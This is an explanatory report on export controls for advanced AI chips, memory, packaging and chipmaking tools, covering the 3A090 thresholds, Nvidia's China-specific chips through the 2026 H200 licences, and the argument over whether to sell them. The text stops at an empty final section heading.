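# Export controls on advanced AI chips and chip packaging: what the rules reach and what they miss

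## How an AI chip is made and how export controls apply to it

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's supply of both AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models, and the machines used to make such chips. Japan and the Netherlands restrict some of the same machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the American rules as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern trade in goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

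The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave a military reason for the controls when it first revised them, arguing that China wants the chips for AI models that would help it overtake the United States and its allies in military strength. It has revised the rules at least once every year since, most recently on 19 November 2026. Much of the difficulty in controlling accelerators is that several industries in several countries contribute to making them, and a rule that suits one industry may not fit another.

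### From design software to data centre

Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, is a useful example because most later accelerators share its basic layout. Nvidia designs it in California and owns no chip factory. Its engineers design the circuits with specialised software, mainly from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys. Such software usually needs a key to run, and in December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified how its controls apply to software keys. American firms earn about 61 per cent of the world's chip-design revenue, according to Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned market survey whose round figures are reliable for little more than the order of magnitude.

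The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. There, a lithography machine projects the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film called photoresist. More than 90 per cent of photoresist comes from Japan. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. The think tank MacroPolo put the price of one at over $150 million and its build time at 18 months. Between exposures, other machines repeatedly deposit, etch, clean and measure the layers of the chip. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make many of these machines.

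Nvidia's foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. TSMC took 70.4 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to a TrendForce figure cited in Parallel's *Semiconductors Market Research Report*. Closelooknet puts its share at the leading edge at 92 per cent.

Sawing up the wafer yields dies, the bare pieces of silicon. To work as an AI accelerator, a processor die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), without which it would spend most of its time waiting for data. HBM consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and wired together vertically. Three companies dominate the market: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with about 88 per cent between them, and Micron in the United States. The analyst Dylan Patel estimates that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export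 Controls*, an account of the December 2024 rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory dies in a single package, with connections dense enough for them to work together. The H100 and most of its rivals use TSMC's CoWoS method, which sets the dies side by side on a thin wiring layer. TSMC and ASE, another Taiwanese company, do about three quarters of the world's advanced packaging. Contract manufacturers, many of them also Taiwanese (including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron), mount the packaged chips in servers, commonly eight to a machine. The servers go to data centres, the largest of which held perhaps 100,000 accelerators at the end of 2024 and cost billions of dollars.

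CoWoS packaging and HBM are in tighter supply than advanced logic dies, which market shares alone do not show. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies. TSMC's most advanced wafers also go into phones and laptops, so an AI company that wants more of them can outbid a phone maker. CoWoS and HBM have no comparable group of other buyers to outbid. Epoch AI also found that all three memory makers have effectively sold out, and big customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including lithography machines.

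### What makes a step a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that their refusal to sell stops or slows the buyer. Export controls can use a chokepoint only if those suppliers are also within the legal reach of a government willing to act. The two conditions are independent, but it is easy to assume the second holds whenever the first does.

EUV lithography meets both conditions, because it has only one supplier and the Dutch government has gone along with the controls. Ordinary packaging and testing meets neither. In MacroPolo's undated breakdown, the United States has 20 per cent of that business, China 25 per cent and the rest of the world 55 per cent, and one of the leading firms, JCET, is Chinese. Some of the machines for depositing layers fall in between. Few companies make them, but CSIS names South Korean firms as a possible replacement for American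 ones in certain categories, and in December 2024 South Korea had no controls equivalent to those of the United States. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that month that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or the Europeans.

A government's willingness to restrict exports can also change when the market has not. Taiwan has had the most important foundry and packaging lines throughout, yet it was not until June 2026 that Taipei was reported to be considering a ban that would extend beyond blacklisted firms and make diverting AI servers to China a crime (James 2026, *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*).

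### Listing a chip by its performance

US law can apply to a sale in five ways: through the item, its use, its user, the way a foreign factory made it, or the Americans who help with the sale. The simplest is to list the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled product an entry number and names the destinations for which it needs a licence. Advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090. BIS simplified that entry in 2023, after one commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the first version.

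The entry rests on two numbers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out in full. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because datasheets count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so in practice the result is the datasheet's figure times the bit length of the numbers used. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Manufacturers often advertise a larger figure for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the rule uses the figure for ordinary, "dense" calculations.

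The other number is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all advanced processes. It excludes memory and dies made with older, planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding these cheap dies to the package.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
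|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, which keeps most gaming hardware out.

The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which multiplied by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. Both figures are more than three times the thresholds in paragraph a. A data-centre chip with a die of that size would need a TPP below 2,400, about 15 per cent of the H100's, to fall outside the entry altogether.

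The rule uses two measures because a limit on TPP alone would let a designer divide the same silicon into smaller chips, each under 4,800, and leave the customer to wire them together. The density test makes that unattractive, because a chip with the H100's density reaches a TPP of 1,600, and so falls under paragraph a, at only 82 square millimetres.

Packaging can also change whether the entry covers a chip, because a chip's TPP is the total for all its processing units. For example, a die of 814 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,300 has a density of 2.8 and is outside the entry. Two of these dies in one package have the same density but a TPP of 4,600, which puts the package in paragraph b.1.

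A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package or stack. The paragraph stops applying once the memory shares a package with a processor and the package's main function is processing. Whether the package is controlled then depends only on the processor's specifications.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into overlapping country groups, which it keeps for different purposes. The most important here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise concerns over national security and missile technology, while A:5 and A:6 cover allies and partners. Memory under paragraph c needs a licence for D:5 and Macau. The list for processors is longer and has just changed. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*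 (2026), the rule of 19 November, removed the worldwide licence requirement that the Biden administration had written in January 2025 and that BIS had never enforced. Processors still need a licence for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sold there will be re-exported. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Wherever the chips are going, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence to receive them.

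### Uses, users, foreign factories and US persons

An end-use control restricts a product because of what the buyer will do with it, even if the product is not on any list of advanced technology. Since October 2022, one such control has barred American firms from knowingly supplying almost any goods or services to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. CSIS calls this the strictest part of the original package, though not necessarily the most effective. Its weakness is that it applies only if the supplier knows how the product will be used. Most machines that can help make a 7-nanometre chip are also useful for making much older 28-nanometre chips, so a buyer can claim to be making the older kind. Industry sources told CSIS that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, Huawei and others had also bought through shell companies and partner firms.

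An end-user control applies to specific buyers. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations to which specified exports need a licence, which it usually refuses, and it added 140 names in a single day in December 2024. The seller doesn't have to guess how a listed buyer will use the product. But the list covers only companies that someone has already found, and registering a new company takes little time. BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends heavily on the sellers' own checks.

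TSMC makes its dies in Taiwan and SK Hynix makes its memory in South Korea, so the controls would matter little if US law covered only goods shipped from America. Two doctrines extend the law to foreign-made products. Under the first, the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product falls under the EAR when controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. The share is usually 25 per cent, but for some products any American content is enough. The rule works for a missile with an American engine but is less effective for a chip, because the American contribution is mostly the tools and software used to make the chip rather than the parts inside it.

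The foreign direct product rule deals with that contribution. It has several versions, all in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, and the one for advanced computing sets three tests for a chip such as the H100. First, the chip must either be the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, or come from a plant of which a "major component" is the product of specified American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one indispensable American-designed machine is enough, and every advanced foundry has many. Second, the product must be of a listed kind, and 3A090 is on the list. The third test is destination. In the text of November 2024, the seller had to know that the chip was going to a country in the listed groups, or to a company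 with its headquarters in D:5 or Macau. BIS has since made this scope worldwide, and the November 2026 rule left it unchanged, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A chip that passes these tests is subject to the EAR but does not necessarily need a licence. That again depends on the item, the destination, the use and the user. For example, an H100 shipped from Taiwan to an ordinary German buyer is under American jurisdiction but needs no licence.

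Other versions of the rule apply to companies that BIS has marked with footnote 1 or 4 on the Entity List. These versions cover any item made with the specified American technology or tools, not only advanced chips, if the company is a party to the deal or the item will go into something the company makes or orders. The United States used a rule of this type to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020.

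In December 2024 BIS went further with chipmaking machines. Exporters must now presume that the rule may apply to any machine that contains an integrated circuit, and establish that it does not before shipping. As written, this could cover every chipmaking machine in the world. CSIS points out that even a Chinese machine full of Chinese chips would be covered, because American equipment helped to make those chips. In practice the United States does not expect Chinese firms inside China to obey. The rule matters for companies in allied countries, which have American customers, suppliers and bank accounts to lose, and it is less strict where the ally has acted itself. Japan, most EU members and others on a list of 33 countries are exempt from certain requirements for these machines. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on that list. The willing government in the second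 half of the chokepoint test therefore need not be the supplier's own.

Finally, the controls apply to people as well as products. US persons (citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone on American soil) need a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even when no product subject to the EAR is transferred. The standard example is an American engineer who services a non-US machine in a Chinese factory.

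### How BIS reviews a licence application

Whether an exporter can get a required licence depends on which of three review policies BIS applies. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can show an unusual reason to grant it, and this is what officials normally mean when they speak of prohibiting a sale. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. In 2023 it adopted that policy for advanced chips going to countries in groups D:1 and D:4 that are not also in D:5, unless the buyer's parent company is in D:5 or Macau. Under case-by-case review, BIS presumes neither outcome. Advanced chips for China fell under the presumption of denial until 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved those with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second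 to case-by-case review. That range includes Nvidia's H200 and the H100, which has a TPP of 15,800. The chips must ship from the United States after an independent American laboratory has tested a sample, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker sells to American users. The presumption of denial still applies to the same chips if they are sent directly from Taiwan to China or are meant for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting them for a data centre in China than for one abroad.

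### Services and factory capacity

Nearly all the controls described above depend on something being moved, such as a chip, a machine or a file of technical data. The EAR regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and a service is not an item. BIS concluded in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For 17 years, then, a Chinese company could lawfully rent computing power abroad on chips it could not buy. The November 2026 rule gets around this problem by regulating the chips in the data centre according to who uses them, and leaves the old opinion partly in effect.

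A direct product may include "processes and services", according to the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary table of the rule's many versions, though the outputs the table lists are items. A company that packages another firm's dies sells labour and the use of its machines. The law can control the dies that enter its plant, the finished chip that leaves and the machines it uses. But the control list has no entry for the joining itself, and if the dies, the memory and the customer are all in the same country, nothing may need to cross a border. The control on US persons does cover acts, but only those of Americans.

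Export controls are even less suited to factory capacity. When TSMC promises a customer a share of next year's CoWoS output, nothing leaves Taiwan and no technology changes hands. Yet the promise may decide who gets accelerators, in a market where Deloitte, the consultancy, describes competition for wafers and packaging as "zero-sum". The licensing rule of January 2026 is a rare attempt to regulate this. An exporter that wants case-by-case review for China must certify that the order will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users, and will not delay any American customer's order. The exporter makes this certification as a condition of a licence, even though the foundry allots the capacity. If the foundry gives the same production line to an unlisted chip for an unlisted customer, no licence is needed and so no certification is required.

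## Nvidia's chips for China, from the A100 to the H200

Between 2022 and 2025, Nvidia designed a series of data-centre chips for Chinese buyers, each meant to stay under the export limit then in force. BIS responded to the first two designs by changing the limit, and to the third by requiring a licence for that specific chip. In January 2026, however, it made it possible to export the H200 to China, a far more powerful chip that Nvidia sells worldwide. By then, the Chinese government had itself begun to restrict such imports.

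### The A800 and H800

The first version of entry 3A090, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its processing performance, measured much as TPP is now, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the usual chip for training large models, met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It needed a licence, as did the newer H100.

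Nvidia cut the speed of the chip-to-chip link to 400 gigabytes per second, left the computing speed unchanged and had the A800 on sale within weeks. The H800 followed in 2023 with the same kind of change. A slower link hampers training because the thousands of chips sharing the work must constantly exchange results, but engineers can hide much of the delay by having the chips calculate while data are in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its technical report of December 2024 describes setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication.

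In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition and introduced the thresholds for TPP and performance density that still apply. Both chips now needed a licence, after about a year in which they could be sold to China without one. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS defends imposing rules at short notice, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and machines. However, the gap in its first rule gave them about a year to stockpile chips.

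### Why the H20 was good at running models

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the 2023 thresholds. The chip performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, or 15 per cent of the H100's. For a die as large as the H100's, the entry starts at a TPP of 2,400, so the H20 fell below the threshold by about 1 per cent. But BIS had set no limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read data from memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3,350.

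That matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory, and it performs only about two operations with each. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte apiece, the chip must read 70 gigabytes and perform 140 billion operations per token. The H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and about 0.5 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, while the H100 takes 20.9 and 0.07 milliseconds. The chip does both at once, so the slower task determines the time per token. For a single user, the H20 is therefore about a fifth faster than the H100, even though the H100 can do arithmetic nearly seven times as fast.

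Serving many users together changes the balance, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With one-byte parameters, reading and arithmetic take equally long when

number of users = operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

This comes to 37 users for the H20 and 295 for the H100. Above 37 users, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20. In practice this happens at a higher number of users, because the chip must also reread a separate record of each user's conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so the H20 can be almost seven times slower than the H100. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, falls somewhere in between because the model must generate those attempts before it can learn from them.

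In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The thresholds in 3A090 did not change. Nvidia told investors that the government was concerned the chips might be used in a Chinese supercomputer, and took a charge of $4.5 billion. Three months later the company announced that officials had promised it licences. Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair NVIDIA's H20 Is a Powerful Chip* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, demanded an explanation and pointed to the H20's part in the rise of DeepSeek.

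The US government granted the licences in August 2025 in return for a share of the revenue. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, a trivial amount for a company of its size.

### The January 2026 rule

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and BIS wrote the policy into a rule the following month. The table shows how each chip's status for China changed. "Denied" means a sale needed a licence under a presumption of denial, and "review" means case-by-case review.

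| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Oct 2022 | Nov 2023 | April 2025 | Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | denied | denied | denied | review |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | no licence needed | denied | denied | review only if also sold in the US |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | denied | denied | denied | review |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | no licence needed | denied | denied | review only if also sold in the US |
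| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | not yet made | no licence needed | licence, by letter | licence, by letter |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | not yet made | denied | denied | review |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | not yet made | not yet made | denied | denied |

The full rule in the Federal Register (2026) applies the memory ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second to all the memory a processor uses, including chips outside its package, so a designer cannot avoid the ceiling by replacing high-bandwidth memory with ordinary graphics memory. BIS had finally limited a processor's memory bandwidth in a published rule, though it set the limit well above the H20's bandwidth. The rule gives AMD's MI325X as an example alongside the H200. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, and BIS seems to have set the TPP ceiling of 21,000 to fit it.

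The rule limits exports of each model to half of its American sales, measured in total TPP since the model's first commercial sale. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its allowance is zero. BIS also limits the policy to chips that were on the American market when it published the rule. These conditions remove the reason for designing another chip for China like the H800, at least if the chip would need this kind of licence.

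The laboratory that tests each shipment must have no financial stake in the deal. It chooses its own sample and checks that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. BIS can use these tests to catch a mislabelled product, but not to learn where the chips go afterwards. Because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, testing them in the United States also brings them through customs, where the US government collects a 25 per cent tariff before they go on to China.

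The customer checks require the exporter to confirm that the buyer is not a military end user and is not on the Entity List, describe the physical security of the site, and submit the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer may not pass on a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to anyone the application did not name unless BIS agrees. Nearly all of this information comes from the Chinese buyer, and the exporter has few means of checking it once the machines are running. BIS can confirm the certifications by any method it chooses, but its small staff limits how many it can check.

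### Licences and deliveries

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to send more than 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, roughly a quarter. If BIS held exporters to the volume limit, Nvidia and AMD must together have shipped at least 1.76 million chips of the same models to American users. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. The Commerce Department has responded to critics that the January rule added security requirements an applicant must meet to get a case-by-case review.

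Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China. The four approvals add up to 31 per cent of the chips licensed, rather than of those sent, and most of the licensed chips never arrived. The Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The January rule excludes military end users as the EAR define them, which is a separate test from the Pentagon's list.

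Deliveries were slow to start. In May 2026 Reuters found that about ten companies had clearance but none had received a chip, and in July Kessler told Congress there had been "very few" shipments. The first sizeable shipments came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent took about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November several large internet companies had received about that number.

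Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, which fits reasonably well with the reports of deliveries. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive the week before, told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had none in its forecast, but gave no reason.

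### How Beijing held the chips back

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has to approve each purchase. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 across all companies, and that they should prefer Chinese processors for running models. Regulators also wanted buyers to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland and steered them to Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run that many.

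About 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia's sales for the quarter would account for only about a seventh of them, so the company has probably not yet sold most of them. American export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so for chips stored there under a valid licence, the remaining barrier is Beijing's import approval.

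Meanwhile, Chinese companies have been paying high prices for AI chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which can reach China only by smuggling, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth more than $35 billion at list price (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of those orders (Stan, *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, 2026), but that would still be 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

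### How much computing power this adds

Nobody outside China has a reliable count of the country's AI chips. In the spring of 2025 Epoch AI found that about 15 per cent of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers was in China and about 75 per cent in the United States. The database covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have had good reason not to disclose their machines since 2022, so China's share could be quite different.

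The H200s are easier to compare with what Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI accelerators, can make in a year, though estimates of that also vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Cs. On paper, a 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, roughly four fifths of an H200's. Multiplying each number of chips by the TPP per chip gives the following ratios.

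| H200s | Compared with 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | Compared with 800,000 Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered (about 50,000 to 80,000) | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Held in Hong Kong (600,000) | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| Licensed (880,000) | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Requested (3.4 million) | 21 | 5.4 |

These figures are rough because they treat every licensed chip as an H200, although some are AMD's slightly stronger MI325X, and ignore memory and software, which would favour Nvidia. Even so, the licences covered more computing power than Huawei planned to produce in a year. The chips that arrived provided at most half as much computing power as Huawei's output, and more likely about a tenth.

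### The argument over selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that the United States should keep the Chinese market. He said in April that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Much of the case rests on software. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA tools, and moving a large project to Huawei's chips takes months of tedious work. Few Chinese companies will choose to do that work while they can buy from Nvidia, so Huawei goes without the revenue and the thousands of bug reports that would improve its product. Continued sales also let Washington cut off supply later, when it might matter more. A ban gives up that option and leaves Huawei with a protected home market from which it can start selling abroad.

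Beijing's conduct is the best evidence for this view. The Chinese government is leaving 600,000 H200s in storage while China's largest companies pay triple for the same product, which it would hardly do if it thought the imports were harmless to its chip industry.

Opponents of the sales reply that the United States would be selling Chinese AI companies what they lack most, computing power. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. He also argued that a lead in AI tends to grow, because AI helps to improve AI (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026)). The expert witnesses also warned that more American chips could greatly strengthen China's AI and its military, though they did not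 think China was about to take the lead, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). A week later the committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block such exports and would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years.

The opponents also dispute the point about dependence. Huawei's output depends on how many dies and how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, and for now it can sell every accelerator it makes. An H200 sold in China therefore adds to the country's supply of accelerators without taking a customer from Huawei. Beijing can also decide how dependent its companies become. If they train models on H200s and run them on Chinese chips, as officials reportedly asked in July, they get the scarce computing power and Huawei still gets its customers.

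The disagreement depends largely on whether Huawei is short of chips or short of buyers. Prices that triple in a year and orders for 3 million second-best graphics cards show that Chinese demand far exceeds supply, so the opponents are right that more H200s would mostly add to China's computing power in the short run. But American controls did not cause the whole shortage. Beijing has kept out the chips in Hong Kong, which alone would roughly match a year of Huawei's production on the higher estimate.

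The longer-term claim about dependence is still untested, because too few H200s have reached Chinese companies to influence which software their engineers learn. It could be tested only when Huawei's chips are plentiful and Nvidia's are also on sale. If Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia even though no shortage forced them to, Huang's argument would look much stronger.

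## ASML's lithography machines and the other tools of a chip factory

The number of accelerators Huawei can make depends largely on the machines its suppliers own, above all SMIC, China's biggest foundry. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, puts tools at 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory. McGuire, the former official who criticised the chip licences for China, was then at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and wants tighter controls on tools. ASML, Tokyo Electron and three American companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the tool market. China has never been able to buy the best lithography machines, but its factories make 7-nanometre chips with older ones.

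### How older machines reach 7 nanometres

A lithography machine can print only so finely in one exposure. The limit is usually given as half the distance from one line to the next:

smallest half-distance = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens or mirror focuses on the wafer. The factor k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Most have an aperture of 0.33. The formula gives a limit of 36 nanometres for immersion DUV machines and 10 for EUV, but in production factories manage about 38 and 13.

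An immersion machine can therefore print lines spaced no closer than about 76 nanometres. Nothing in a 7-nanometre chip has to measure 7 nanometres, and the tightest wires in TSMC's version repeat every 40. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 using only immersion machines. It split the densest layers between two exposures, each of which printed every other line. Four passes reduce the spacing to 19 nanometres, which is finer than the roughly 28 nanometres a 5-nanometre-class chip needs.

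Factories can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two thinner lines in its place. This saves an exposure but adds rounds of deposition and etching. A factory without EUV therefore needs more and better deposition and etching machines, so controls on those tools make it harder to do without EUV.

Repeated patterning slows production. An immersion machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour processes only 69 an hour if a layer needs four exposures, compared with about 160 for an EUV machine that needs one. Yield, the share of dies that work, also falls, because every extra pass has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. If each pass ruined 1 per cent of the dies, 30 extra passes would ruin about a quarter of them. Intel could buy any tool it wanted, but still brought its 10-nanometre chips to volume production about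 three years late, in 2019, largely because of trouble with repeated patterning.

### What each government controls

The United States bars all exports to China of tools needed specifically for advanced chips. It bars a wider group of tools, useful for both old and new chips, only from certain factories. The end-use control of October 2022 bars even ordinary American tools from Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which for processors means chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below.

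At Washington's request, the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. In September 2023 it began to require export licences for the newer immersion machines, and from the start of 2024 ASML could no longer expect to get those licences for China. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export control list in July 2023. Neither country's rules name China, but both require a licence for sales there. In the table, "all of China" means that a seller needs a licence for any Chinese buyer.

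| Tool | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | all of China | all of China | no Japanese maker; some related mask and coating equipment, all of China |
| Newer immersion DUV | all of China | all of China | all of China |
| Older immersion DUV | certain factories | licence needed since 2024, still sold to many factories | still sold to many factories |
| Etching | advanced types, all of China | little production | three types, all of China |
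| Deposition | advanced types, all of China | certain advanced types, all of China | eleven types, all of China |
| Inspection and measurement | advanced types, all of China | certain types since April 2025, all of China | mainly equipment for EUV masks, all of China |
| Ordinary tools for advanced factories | barred | mostly allowed | mostly allowed |

McGuire considers the allies' countrywide lists in line with the American one. The bigger difference, shown in the bottom row, is that Tokyo Electron can sell an ordinary etching machine to a factory that Lam Research is barred from supplying with anything.

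The American and allied lists also share a gap in their coverage of older immersion machines. The countrywide limit covers machines with an overlay, the error in placing one pattern on top of another, of 1.5 nanometres or less. ASML's 1980Di, with 1.6, falls just outside. Only Dutch and Japanese companies make immersion machines, and McGuire says that China could not make advanced chips without them. In 2024, China bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines, 70 per cent of the company's output, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. ASML has plausibly attributed part of the surge to a backlog of Chinese orders that it could fill once other customers cut back.

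### The December 2024 rule

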